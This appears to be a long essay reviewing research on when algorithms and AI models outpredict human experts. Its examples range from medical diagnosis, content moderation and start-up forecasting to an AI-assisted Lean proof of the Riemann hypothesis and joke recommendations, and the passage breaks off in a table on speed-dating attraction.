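Suppose there are 20 extra yes-or-no facts, of which the doctor can learn at most two, and every combination of facts has its own unrelated severity. If the doctor learns two, the other 18 can combine in 262,144 ways, and the doctor's estimate is an average over all of them. These averages hardly differ, with a standard deviation only 1/512 of that of severity itself. The doctor can choose which facts to learn in 211 ways, but even the best choice would typically move the estimate by only about 0.5% of the standard deviation of severity. Adding facts to the list creates more choices, but the differences between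 the estimates shrink much faster than the number of choices grows.

A patient who wants an accurate diagnosis should therefore choose the algorithm. If the doctor considers 10% of the facts and the algorithm 90%, this holds for any list of at least 14 facts, under a mild condition on the patient's preferences. Someone who dislikes risk and whose wage equals his evaluation should instead choose the human evaluator, because she knows less and her evaluations therefore vary less from person to person.

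The result depends mostly on the assumption that patients know nothing about the extra facts. In the example with 20 facts, even an algorithm that received 18 of them would explain only a quarter of the variation in severity. Real illnesses are rarely so chaotic, and Iakovlev and Liang's two exceptions seem closer to ordinary life. Context can remain valuable if few facts matter and a conversation can cover them all, or if the person already knows what a fact implies. Someone who lived near Chernobyl in 1986, for instance, knows to mention it when a doctor is checking for thyroid disease. Meehl's broken leg is another fact whose effect everybody understands. The model also leaves out information that only the human can obtain, so it doesn't show that private information loses its value.

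Unlike the algorithm in this theory, a language model doesn't need a fixed list of facts, because a patient can tell it anything. But it may ignore what it learns or give it the wrong weight. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and language models rated new products, with or without an extra sentence of context. The sentence changed people's ratings but had little effect on the models'. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), explanatory context helped language models judge whether requests were safe on one set of prompts but made no significant difference on another. Most of the models did ignore irrelevant context.

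### When people define the answer

Content moderators, who decide which posts a platform should remove, judge both what Cunningham calls internal properties and what he calls external ones. Whether a comment is hateful is an internal property, because it depends only on the content, and whether a photograph came from a real camera is an external one.

Some properties of a message, such as its word count, don't depend on opinion, and a computer can count words better than any moderator. But a comment is hateful only because of how people understand it, so a program can't discover hatefulness that every reader has missed.

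A program can still beat individual readers just by removing the variation between them. Suppose 70% of readers would call a comment hateful, and the platform's policy is to follow the majority. An individual reader gives the correct answer 70% of the time, while a program that has learned the majority view always does. If the platform instead compares each answer with the opinion of one randomly chosen reader, the program agrees 70% of the time, which is the most any program could achieve on this comment. A second reader agrees only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

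When the correct answer is one person's own reaction, such as whether she finds a joke funny, averaging has no advantage over her, because she is right by definition. But her friends have to guess what she will find funny, and a program with a long record of her reactions might guess better than they do.

Cunningham points out that many tests of AI use human labels as the correct answers, so they can't show when computers have overtaken people. Researchers can avoid this problem for software that reads scans by checking its answers against biopsies, but they have no equivalent check for whether a comment is hateful.

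A platform must also decide whose interpretation of a post to use. Some people use "globalist" as a code word for Jews, and the average reader may not understand it as the intended readers do. After Facebook banned gun sales on its Marketplace, sellers listed gun cases instead, and buyers understood that the guns were for sale. When Facebook banned the cases too, sellers listed gun stickers. A program trained on the average person's ratings would miss such messages until the average person learned the code. Moderators who know the community have an advantage because they have information the program lacks. The platform could reduce that advantage by giving the program more context about the sender and audience.

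### Working out what an outcome is worth

Agrawal and colleagues assume that people have to work out how much they would value each outcome, which takes time and effort, whereas most theories of decision-making assume that people already know. The paper's examples are card fraud and radiology, but the model also applies to a man with early prostate cancer choosing between surgery and monitoring. Surgery can cause incontinence and impotence, and some of these cancers would never have caused harm.

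The cancer is in one of two states: either it would spread or it wouldn't. Monitoring is the safe option, and the model gives it the same known value *S* in both states. This simplification is harmless because only the difference in value between the options matters. In each state, surgery is worth either *R*, which is more than *S*, or *r*, which is less. The man doesn't know which until he has thought about living with the side effects. Before he does, the chance that surgery is worth *R* in any given state is *v*.

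Suppose *S* = 60, *R* = 100, *r* = 0 and *v* = 0.5, and the two states are equally likely. If the man loses nothing by thinking, he can expect the following.

| What he has | What he does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither prediction nor judgement | Chooses monitoring, because surgery averages 50 | 60 |
| A perfect prediction only | Chooses monitoring, because surgery still averages 50 in either state | 60 |
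| Judgement only | Chooses surgery if it is better in both states | 70 |
| Both | Chooses surgery if it is better in the state he is in | 80 |

The prediction is worth 10 to this man once he has used his judgement to work out what he wants. Until then it is worth nothing, however good the algorithm becomes.

A prediction also saves effort. Suppose thinking about one state takes long enough to reduce the value of whatever follows by a tenth. Without a prediction, the man's best plan is to think about only one state, which gives him an expected value of about 61. If he knows which state he is in, he can think about that one alone, and the expected value rises to 72. Agrawal and colleagues prove that better judgement generally makes predictions more valuable, except when judgement is so easy that people would think about every possibility anyway.

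The model assumes that the value a man places on surgery if his cancer will spread is unrelated to the value he places on it if the cancer won't. In reality, most men would value surgery more if the cancer were going to spread. If all men agreed that surgery was worthwhile in that case and not otherwise, a perfect prediction would raise the expected value from 60 to 80 without further thought, and a hospital could automate the choice. People therefore keep an advantage in judgement only to the extent that their values differ in ways nobody has recorded.

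Agrawal and colleagues accept that people can sometimes program their judgement into a machine. Self-driving cars are possible partly because someone can specify what the car should do in each situation. The researchers speculate that machines could handle both common situations, where people already know the best action, and unpredictable ones, where people can do no better than follow a default rule. Human judgement would be most useful in situations between these two, where a good prediction is available but the situation is too rare for anyone to have decided in advance what to do.

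Joshua Gans, one of the three economists, later asked whether developers should build people's values into a prediction model or leave users to apply their own. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, starts from a simple rule. A person should act when the probability exceeds

cost of acting needlessly / (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act).

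A man who thinks leaving a spreading cancer untreated is three times as bad as a needless operation should have surgery when the chance of spread is above 25%. Another man, who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, should have it only when the chance is above 50%. At a predicted chance of 30%, the first should choose surgery and the second monitoring. A model trained to suit the first man might not distinguish between risks that matter to the second.

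Gans proves that training a model neutrally and applying values afterwards is at least as good for every user as building the values into training, if building them in reduces the benefit of learning fine distinctions. Some common ways of weighting errors don't meet this condition. The result can also reverse when people have trouble turning probabilities into decisions, because a model with built-in values does part of that work for them.

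### Knowledge that changes no decision

The same rule explains why a doctor's private information may improve a prediction without improving the decision. Suppose an algorithm estimates the chance of spread at 30%, and a doctor's examination would change that estimate to 20% or 40% with equal probability. The examination would reduce the expected squared error by 0.01 for both men. But the man with the 50% threshold would choose monitoring either way, so the examination would not improve his decision.

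The man with the 25% threshold switches from surgery to monitoring if the chance falls to 20%. If the harm of a needless operation counts as 1, his expected harm is then 0.8 with surgery and 0.6 with monitoring. The examination therefore reduces his expected harm by 0.2 half the time, or by 0.1 on average.

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) defines boundary regret as the expected loss from sticking with the algorithm's choice after hearing what the human knows. The paper proves that this loss equals the value of consulting the human, provided that the options and their payoffs are fixed and everyone updates their beliefs correctly.

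They also tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, using a computer model and five radiologists who looked for five conditions. For each radiologist, they treated the majority opinion of the other four as the correct answer. They estimated how much each radiologist's reading improved the model's prediction and how much it improved the resulting decision. They then calculated the gain from showing a radiologist only 10% of the cases, chosen in different ways. The gains depend on the payoffs in each setting, so they are comparable only within a row.

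| Which error is worse | Threshold for action | Correlation between better prediction and better decision | Gain, cases chosen by value to the decision | Gain, cases chosen by value to the prediction | Gain, random cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 0.48 | 0.088 | 0.046 | 0.039 |
| Missed condition, five times as bad | 17% | −0.05 | 0.100 | 0.061 | 0.053 |
| False alarm, five times as bad | 83% | −0.11 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

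In the first two settings, choosing cases by how much a radiologist would improve the prediction was only slightly better than choosing them at random. Choosing cases near the threshold, without estimating what the radiologist might add, did much better, with gains of 0.074 and 0.097. A hospital could therefore get much of the benefit just by sending radiologists the cases closest to the threshold.

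When a false alarm was counted as five times as bad as a missed condition, the radiologist's private information had no estimated value for the decision in 97.4% of the cases where the radiologist and the model disagreed most. Few hospitals would weigh the two errors that way. With the opposite and more realistic weighting, the figure was 28.3%. The study therefore shows that private information can be useless for a decision, but not that it usually is.

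### Learning what people cannot state

The main objection to the case for human advantage is that a model can learn people's intuitive knowledge from many of their recorded judgements. Cunningham (2013), in *Biases and Implicit Knowledge*, explains why people can't easily extract this knowledge themselves. In his model, a person's automatic judgement draws on knowledge that they can't consciously inspect. They are aware only of the resulting judgement, and have to combine it with facts that it ignored.

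He compares this to attending an auction of packets of baseball cards with your sister. She remembers what every card is worth but can't recognise forgeries, so you check for those. You don't know the prices, and she tells you only the total value of each packet. If a packet contains a forged Babe Ruth card, you know her total is too high, but not by how much. You may therefore bid more for this packet than for one with a forged Ty Cobb card, although both forgeries are worthless.

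You can learn more by hearing her value several packets. If she values Ruth and Cobb together at $90, Ruth and Young at $70, and Cobb and Young at $60, then Ruth must be worth $50, Cobb $40 and Young $20. A model trained on thousands of human judgements can do something similar with far more features, even if the people who made those judgements couldn't explain them.

Once the model has learned the values, it can also use them to search. You would struggle to find three cards worth exactly $100 without your sister's help, but a program with a price for each card could check every combination. Similarly, few people can think of an English word with five vowels in a row, but most recognise one when they see "queueing". Cunningham argues that a model that accurately predicts human judgements contains the tacit knowledge behind them, so developers could use that knowledge in ways people can't.

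This weakens the protection that human-defined answers give people. You remain the authority on whether a joke is funny to you, but a program that predicted your reaction well could test a million jokes and show you the one it rated highest. That joke's predicted appeal would probably be too high, because the highest predictions tend to include the largest errors. Suppose the jokes' true appeal and the model's errors are normally distributed with the same variance. The top-rated joke would have a predicted appeal of about 6.9 standard deviations above average but a true appeal of only about 3.4. It would still be exceptionally funny, but a model whose errors were larger on unusual jokes could do much worse.

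Imitation also can't recover private information the model never receives. In the illustration with *x* and *z*, a program that predicts the human's forecast from *x* alone removes her noise, but it keeps her wrong weight on *x* and loses *z*. Its error is (1 − *b*)² + γ². This is 0.46, better than the human's 0.66, when her intuition is weak and little information is unrecorded, but it is 0.61, worse than her 0.11, when her intuition is good and much information is unrecorded. Recording more of her judgements wouldn't help in either case unless someone also recorded what she saw.

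### Putting local knowledge on record

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much of what matters in an economy is knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which lorry is half empty or which customer likes peppermint ice cream. He thought decisions should stay with the people on the spot because nobody could gather all this knowledge in one place.

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI is undermining this conclusion by turning local knowledge into data that companies can copy and move. AI can make old paper records searchable, and learn experts' tacit skills from transcripts or recordings of their eye movements. It can also find patterns that no person could, for example in financial transactions. A shopkeeper might once have known better than a distant executive what her customers wanted, but Walmart's headquarters can now analyse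 detailed sales data from all its shops.

Sales data have a gap like the one selective labels create. They show what customers bought, but not what they would have bought if the shop had stocked it. A shopkeeper who talks to customers may hear about the missing product, but headquarters will learn of it only if someone records the conversation.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model also shows why people may stop acquiring local knowledge. Suppose a café manager is deciding how much effort to put into learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. She has more reason to learn if she owns the café and its ovens, because only then can she still profit from that knowledge after a dispute with the parent company. It is therefore more efficient for her to own the café while her knowledge can't be transferred. Once AI can transfer it, the company may do better by owning everything and coordinating its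 cafés centrally. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralisation can weaken people's incentives to develop skills. If local managers stop learning about new tastes, the company's records may go out of date.

Values are harder to record than local knowledge, because people may not have worked them out yet. The man with prostate cancer may not know how much he would mind incontinence until he has talked to men who live with it. If enough such men recorded how they felt before and after surgery, a model could learn to predict how he would feel, perhaps more accurately than he could himself. Prediction would then replace part of his judgement, but he would still have to decide how much those feelings should count against a longer life.

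## Start-ups, scientific hypotheses and proofs: complex problems with checkable answers

Some questions are as complicated as how much a man should mind incontinence but, unlike that one, have answers that can be checked. Sales show whether customers want a new product, data can contradict a scientific hypothesis, and a computer can check a mathematical proof. Investors, scientists and mathematicians spend years learning about such questions, and much of what they learn is intuitive. If rich knowledge were enough to keep experts ahead of AI, they should still beat it on these questions.

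### Thirty ventures with unknown outcomes

A fair test of AI forecasting needs outcomes that could not have been in the models' training data. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) used 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. They chose the American projects that were closest to their deadlines, had goals of at least $10,000 and had launched after the models' training data ended. The forecasters made their predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, and the researchers archived them publicly before the final totals were known.

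Models and people received the same summaries of about 500 words, which GPT-5 had written from the project pages. The summaries left out the product's name, the money raised so far and any comments from backers. Each of 19 language models compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, and predicted which would raise more money. This gave 870 comparisons per model, and the number of wins determined a project's rank.

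The human forecasters were 346 managers recruited online and three investors. Each manager compared only three pairs of projects, and the researchers combined all their answers into one ranking. The investors were students or recent graduates of a leading business school who had worked in fields such as venture capital and investment banking. They ranked all 30 projects from printed summaries, on camera, so that they couldn't consult an AI.

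The main score was the rank correlation,

1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of projects and *d* is the difference between a project's predicted and actual rank. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for random ones. The "typical miss" below is the square root of the average *d*², worked out from the rank correlation.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Typical miss | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money captured |
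|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 6 places | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 9 places | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 11 places | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 12 places | 52% | under 50% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 12 places | 50% | 19% |

With only 30 projects, the gap between Gemini and the best investor falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level. Gemini was also the best of 19 models, so its score may partly reflect luck. But the 19 models averaged 0.51, still above the best of the three investors. The models scored slightly lower on a second set of 26 projects, which no people ranked. Better human forecasters than those tested may also exist. Csaszar points out in Smelser's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (2026) that strategy has no recognised champion to test a machine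 against, whereas chess had Garry Kasparov.

The last column of the table compares how much a forecaster's top five projects raised with how much the real top five raised. Two products, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised 78% of the real top five's total, so the column mostly shows whether a forecaster put both in the top five. The managers did, although they ranked the other projects poorly. A random ranking would put both in its top five 2.3% of the time.

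The forecasting problem may have been less complex than it looks. Thirteen of the projects were in Kickstarter categories for physical products, such as hardware and gadgets, and 17 were in categories for apps, software or websites. A rule that ranked every physical product above all the others, and treated the projects within each group as tied, would have had a rank correlation of about 0.63, higher than any of the three investors or the average model. The comparison is unfair to them because we can choose this rule only after seeing the results. Still, it suggests that a forecaster could do well without understanding each business in depth, by giving enough weight to one obvious cue, much as Meehl's formulas did.

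### Why adding a human lowered the score

When Csaszar and colleagues averaged Gemini's ranking with the best investor's, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.67. They call this an "augmentation trap", in which human judgement adds errors to a more accurate forecast.

Suppose two forecasts have correlations of *r*₁ and *r*₂ with the outcome and *k* with each other. Their equally weighted average then has a correlation with the outcome of

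(*r*₁ + *r*₂) / √(2(1 + *k*)).

If we treat the rankings as ordinary scores, the result of 0.67 implies that *k* was about 0.58. If the investor had been just as accurate but had agreed with Gemini less, with *k* below 0.29, averaging would have improved on Gemini. With *k* at 0.58, even ideal weights would not raise the combined score noticeably above 0.74. The investor's ranking therefore seems to have contained almost no useful information that Gemini's lacked.

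The investors may have had less to add to the AI than the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did, because everyone in the tournament read the same summary and nobody had private information. An investor who could meet the founders or handle a prototype might improve on the model's forecast. The researchers also combined the rankings afterwards, so the result doesn't show what would happen if an investor and a model discussed each project.

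### Reasoning against the data

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that forecasts from past data suit routine choices but not the most important decisions. They say new knowledge often begins with a belief that goes beyond the evidence or even against it, a mismatch they call data-belief asymmetry. A person with such a belief works out what would have to be true for it to be right, then runs experiments to produce the missing data.

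Their main example is powered flight. In 1888, the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and concluded that people would never fly. The Wright brothers instead asked what makes flight possible, and identified three problems: lift, propulsion and steering. They watched how birds position their wings in a turn, built a wind tunnel to test wing shapes, and found that an earlier pioneer's figures for lift were too high. They flew in 1903, weeks after the *New York Times* had estimated that success would take one to ten million years.

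Felin and Sako's *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?* applies the argument to start-ups. Investors and hotel experts dismissed Airbnb, but its founders believed that strangers would stay in each other's homes if someone could solve the problem of trust. Felin and Sako also cite research in which disagreement among judges was the best predictor of a start-up's eventual value. This supports their view that the best ventures are contrarian, but an algorithm could also use the amount of disagreement to predict value.

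Stronger evidence is their report that venture capital firms using data analytics favour start-ups that resemble earlier ones and are less likely to become major successes. If so, a model could rank ordinary projects well and still miss the next Airbnb. The Kickstarter tournament can't test this, because none of its 30 projects was nearly as important as Airbnb, and the researchers measured success over weeks rather than years.

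The tournament also tested only how well forecasters could evaluate ventures that someone else had invented. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, an introduction to a journal's special issue, distinguishes four levels of strategic reasoning. At the lowest, strategists ask what will happen if present trends continue. At the highest, they ask what new model of cause and effect would make a desired future possible. The forecasters worked near the lowest level and the Wright brothers at the highest. Csaszar and colleagues accept that their results don't refute Felin and Holweg.

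The history of flight doesn't show that people forecast better by ignoring evidence, either. Felin and Holweg acknowledge that they picked a belief that turned out to be right, and that it is hard to tell such beliefs from delusions in advance. As with Meehl's broken legs, we would also need to count the failures. Someone can also accept a pessimistic forecast and still make the attempt. If a flying machine has a 1% chance of working and success is worth 200 times the cost of the attempt, the expected return is twice the cost. The decision to try then depends on a judgement of what success is worth, and the forecaster who expected failure may have estimated the odds correctly.

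### Theories tested against data

Scientists also start from theories about causes, so they should predict results well if Felin and Holweg are right. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 language models with 13 senior social scientists and 60 doctoral students. The question was which features of an academic paper predict whether its title and abstract discuss racial or gender inequality. Possible features included the estimated share of female authors and whether the paper appeared in a social science journal.

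For each kind of inequality, the participants proposed a causal theory and predicted which single features would matter most. They also predicted which of 78 possible pairs of features would have the most important interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on the other. This made four tasks. The researchers compared the answers with the strongest patterns that machine learning found in the papers.

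Scores ran from −1 to 1, and random choices would average 0. On the interaction tasks, theorists gained a third of a point for each of the three strongest pairs they named with the right direction, and lost a third of a point for each one they named with the wrong direction.

| Task | AI models | All people | Senior scientists | People who had published on inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.416 | 0.411 | 0.415 | 0.412 |
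| Gender, single features | 0.624 | 0.578 | 0.585 | 0.565 |
| Race, interactions | 0.400 | 0.128 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Gender, interactions | −0.013 | −0.005 | 0.051 | 0.118 |

The models' predictions were significantly closer to the data than people's on two tasks, single features for gender and interactions for race. Nearly everyone did poorly on interactions for gender, but the senior scientists did better than the models, and people who had published on the subject did better still.

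That lead is weak evidence that expertise gives people an advantage over the models on the hardest problems. The senior scientists made 39 choices and picked the right direction only two more times than the wrong one. The models made 75 choices and picked the wrong direction one more time than the right one. Neither the senior scientists' lead nor the published experts' lead was statistically significant, and on the other interaction task the models scored about twice as high as either group.

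People had a clearer advantage as a group. When Li and colleagues pooled the predictions about single features for race, the human score rose to 0.584, while the models' score rose only to 0.475. People's predictions differed more from one another, so more of their errors cancelled out. The models tended to make the same mistakes, presumably because they had learned from much the same texts.

People and models also made some of the same mistakes. On the gender task, every person and model that chose the interaction between female authors and social science journals predicted that the two features would reinforce each other, but the interaction in the data was negative.

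The comparison is a limited test of Felin and Holweg's argument. They think theories are for running experiments that produce new data, which the participants couldn't do. The patterns were also only correlations, so a theory could be valuable without predicting them. A task about academic papers may also suit language models, which are trained on far more papers than any scientist has read.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

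Mathematics is a harder test because mathematicians have deep intuition and good opportunities to develop it. A failed argument usually breaks down at a definite step, which gives them the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider essential. If rich knowledge alone kept experts ahead of AI, mathematicians should have stayed ahead.

On 20 November 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Claude, an AI model made by his employer, Anthropic. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. It limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge published no paper, only code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

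The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified that the proof was correct. They confirmed four things:

- The hypothesis, as written in Lean's shared library of mathematics, says what mathematicians mean by it.
- Alpöge's 17 million lines of code compile without errors.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly the one in the library.
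- Several independently written checkers accept the proof.

Other famous problems have been solved in a similar way. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and wrote all of it in Lean, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Progress has been quick. In 2024, a Google DeepMind system reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, according to a timeline on Lean's website.

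An expert worked with the model on the Riemann proof, so it was not a contest between a person and a machine. The proof draws on published results and on a library that people built. Combining such results is an example of Cunningham's interpolation, and a far more impressive one than answering questions in Catalan. But the model can't have been imitating the best expert, because no expert had a proof to imitate. Mathematicians' intuition had failed to solve the problem for 167 years before an AI helped to solve it.

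The proof also counts against one of Felin and Holweg's stronger claims, that a language model "cannot go beyond the realms covered by the inputs". They were writing about the models of 2024, and they allow that future systems might reason as people do. They imagine a model trained on everything written by 1633, which would reject Galileo's view that the Earth moves round the Sun because most texts said the opposite. But astronomers needed new observations to settle how the planets move, whereas a proof follows from things already known. AI's success in mathematics therefore doesn't show that a model can do without experiments.

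### What a reliable checker makes possible

A checkable answer helps an AI in two ways, and neither requires it to have better intuition than a mathematician.

The first is search. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, 5,000 of them have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one correct proof. But someone still has to identify the correct proofs. A checker that wrongly accepted 1% of the bad ones would pass about 50 of them along with about five correct ones, so only about one in eleven accepted proofs would be correct. Lean is reliable enough to avoid this problem. Jokes have no equally reliable checker, so a search for the funniest one can end up choosing a joke that was merely overrated.

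Checking each step helps even more with long proofs. If a proof has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will get the whole proof right only 0.5% of the time. If it can check each step and try it up to three times, that rises to 95%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which they aren't in real proofs, and someone still has to find a route that leads to the theorem. A mathematician's intuition is valuable for choosing that route, but a model with poorer intuition can make up for some of the difference by trying many more routes.

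The second way is to train the model against outcomes, as in chess. It can practise on as many theorems as its developers can pay for, and selective labels are not a problem because the checker can test any attempt.

The Wright brothers' wind tunnel similarly let them compare many wing shapes quickly, without building and risking a full-sized aircraft each time. Once such a tunnel exists, a program can search through wing shapes too. Felin and Holweg's example best supports a human advantage in the earlier work of deciding that lift was the problem to solve and finding a way to measure it.

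Start-ups allow much less of this kind of search. An investor can't launch the same company 5,000 times, and the result may take years and depend partly on luck. The models in the tournament had to rely mainly on what they had learned from text, so their lead over the investors can't have come from trial and error on the ventures. Developers could train models on the results of past ventures, but those records contain no results for ideas that nobody funded.

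Even in mathematics, a checker tests only whether a proof is correct, so mathematicians could be sure that the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was true before they could fully explain why. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files of Alpöge's code passed his checks by 21 November. A day later, the draft of his guide for human readers ran to 265 pages and still lacked a proof of the argument's central inequality.

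## Predicting what a person will find funny, read or be attracted to

Only a person's own reaction determines whether a joke is funny to her. Her friends have to predict that reaction, and so does she until she hears the joke. The claim that people predict taste better than algorithms therefore needs two tests. One compares an algorithm's predictions of her reactions with other people's, and the other compares them with her own.

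### Friends and spouses guessing at jokes

*Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared an algorithm with people's friends and relatives at predicting which jokes a person would find funny. The researchers chose this task because people should have many advantages at it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes one of the experiments in Valley News. Sixty-one pairs of visitors to a Chicago museum, mostly friends or relatives, sat at separate computers and rated the same 12 jokes. Each person then saw four of their partner's ratings, chosen at random, and predicted the other eight. The algorithm also predicted from four ratings, but it had learned from the ratings of 454 people how reactions to any four of the jokes relate to reactions to the rest. The 454 included the participants, though any one person would have had little influence on the model.

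The algorithm narrowly beat the human predictors. It picked the jokes people found funniest 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the humans, according to a Forbes article quoted in *It's No Joke*. The article gives the number of pairs as 75 rather than 61, and says that 71% of the participants had known each other for more than five years. Sunstein says the algorithm was also more accurate in several other contests, which involved thousands of people.

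### How a program that knows nothing about humour can win

The algorithm used only ratings, not the content of the jokes. To see how ratings could be enough, suppose each rating is the sum of a joke's general appeal and one person's particular reaction to it. Let *s* be the share of the variation in ratings that comes from general appeal.

1. Two people's ratings of the same jokes then have a correlation of *s*. Someone who assumes that her friend likes whatever she likes will make predictions with that correlation.
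2. A program that knows each joke's average rating makes predictions with a correlation of √*s*. This is higher than *s* whenever *s* is between 0 and 1.
3. If ratings follow a normal distribution, a predictor with a correlation of *r* puts two jokes in the right order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

If *s* is 0.12, a woman who relies only on her own taste will be right 54% of the time, and a program that uses only the jokes' popularity will be right 61% of the time. The value of *s* is invented, but the example shows that popularity alone could account for a score like the algorithm's. Real people scored 57%, which in this example would mean that they knew something about their partners as well as their own taste.

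The average of 454 ratings measures a joke's general appeal about 21 times as precisely as one person's rating, because individual quirks mostly cancel out. The four sample ratings can add information about the particular person. One of the jokes was about a customer who wants a new boomerang and asks how to throw the old one away. If people who like it also tend to like other puns, the program can learn the connection from the ratings alone. A friend may notice the same connection but, like Goldberg's psychologists, not know how much weight to give it.

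The experiment left out some of what friends are good at, such as making up a new joke or choosing one that suits the moment. All the jokes came from a fixed list that hundreds of people had rated, and a program that relies on ratings can't predict reactions to a joke nobody has rated.

### When human recommenders do better

Some earlier research favoured human recommenders. *Recommendation as Generalization* (Bourgin, Abbott and Griffiths, 2020) cites two papers from 2001 in which people on average preferred their friends' recommendations to those of automated systems. It also cites a 2008 experiment in which even strangers could outperform an automated recommender when recommending to people with unusual tastes. A program that learns from similar users has little data to use when few users are similar, but a stranger who knows what a film is about can still make a reasonable guess.

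Experiments by Bourgin and colleagues show that people may prefer recommendations that seem human even when humans predict badly. Participants saw one to five songs from a real playlist and tried to pick out others that belonged to it. The choices included seven songs from the playlist, seven others of the same genre and seven from other genres. Participants did poorly at this and at a version using lists of books, while a standard recommender, which picks items that often appear together, did well at both.

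A model of how people generalise from examples also did well. It treats each known playlist as a guess about what the listener wants, and gives most weight to short playlists that contain all the example songs. For example, if three songs appear on both a 10-song list and a 100-song list, the shorter list gets 1,000 times as much weight, before the model adjusts for popularity.

In a second experiment, new participants saw part of a list and four sets of recommendations, supposedly from four friends of the person who had made it. They chose the human-like model's set most often for both music and books, but when they rated items one at a time, they preferred the standard recommender's books. The researchers had made the list by mixing two real ones, so it had no real owner. The results therefore show which recommendations seem sensible to other people, which may not be the ones a listener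 or reader would enjoy.

This may help explain why people resist algorithms that predict their tastes better than their friends do. Yeomans and colleagues found that people were reluctant to rely on the joke algorithm, partly because they thought human recommendations were easier to understand.

### An editor against an algorithm

A newspaper editor has to predict what readers will want to read. Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021), in *The Editor and the Algorithm*, tested an algorithm against the editors of a large German news site from December 2017 to May 2018. On each visit, the fourth article on the homepage was randomly either the editor's choice or the algorithm's. The editor chose one article for everybody, while the algorithm estimated which category each reader was most likely to click on and chose from about 80 articles the editor had already put on the homepage.

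| Comparison | Clicks on the algorithm's choice, relative to the editor's |
|---|---|
| All visits | 1.1% fewer |
| The same reader's visits with and without the algorithm | About 4% more |
| Readers with up to 3 earlier visits | Fewer |
| Readers with 50 earlier visits | 18.5% more |
| Six days without new data on readers | 11% fewer |

The researchers emphasise the 4% gain, which comes from comparing each reader's clicks under the two conditions. That comparison leaves out readers who came only once, about 20% of the sample. Because the versions were assigned at random, the 1.1% loss is a fair summary of all visits. The algorithm was better for regular readers but did not improve the site's results across all visitors.

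When the algorithm had little data on a reader, it relied on what other people were clicking on. This worked about as well as the editor's choice for readers with typical tastes, but worse for those with unusual ones, much as in the 2008 experiment. The algorithm began to outperform the editor after about five visits, and its advantage grew little after 50.

The algorithm also needed recent data. A programmer had written the year 2017 into the code, so the algorithm stopped receiving new data about individual readers on 1 January 2018. Nobody noticed for six days, and in that time the editor regained the lead. The algorithm's losses were smaller for readers with a longer history on the site.

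Editors also did better on days with surprising news, such as developments in Germany's coalition talks or gold medals at the Winter Olympics. The algorithm updated its predictions only once a day, and a reader's past clicks couldn't show how much a new event mattered, which an editor could judge by reading the story. Such news is like the broken leg in Meehl's example, except that it affected thousands of readers at once.

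The paper has since appeared in *Management Science*. Kizielewicz (2023) reports in *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?* that more experienced editors did better against the algorithm, and that the best combination of editors and algorithm could increase clicks by up to 13%. For example, a site could show the editor's choice to new visitors, and to everyone on days with major news, and show the algorithm's choice to regular readers at other times.

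Readers may click on a lurid headline and then wish they hadn't, so clicks don't always show what readers want. Kleinberg et al. (2023) call this an inversion problem, because the real goal depends on a mental state that has to be inferred from behaviour. The German algorithm also led people to read about a narrower range of subjects. Claussen and colleagues argue that clicks are still a reasonable measure of the editors' goals, because the site depends on advertising and its homepage favoured popular categories.

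### Which pairs will be attracted

In *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?*, Joel, Eastwick and Finkel used machine learning to predict attraction between students who had not yet met. The 350 students first answered questions about their personality, values, looks and what they wanted in a partner. One or two weeks later, at events in 2005 and 2007, each went on about 12 four-minute speed dates. After each date, they rated how much they liked and desired the other person on a scale from 1 to 9.

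The researchers divided each rating into parts. Suppose the average rating is 5, Tom tends to rate women 1 point above average, and men tend to rate Maya 0.5 points above average. We would expect Tom to give Maya 6.5. If he gives her 8, the extra 1.5 points reflect either a particular attraction to her or measurement error.

| Part of the rating | Share of all variation | How much of that part the program predicted |
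|---|---|---|
| How much a person likes dates in general | 12–14% | 5–18% |
| How much dates like a person in general | 23–26% | 18–27% |
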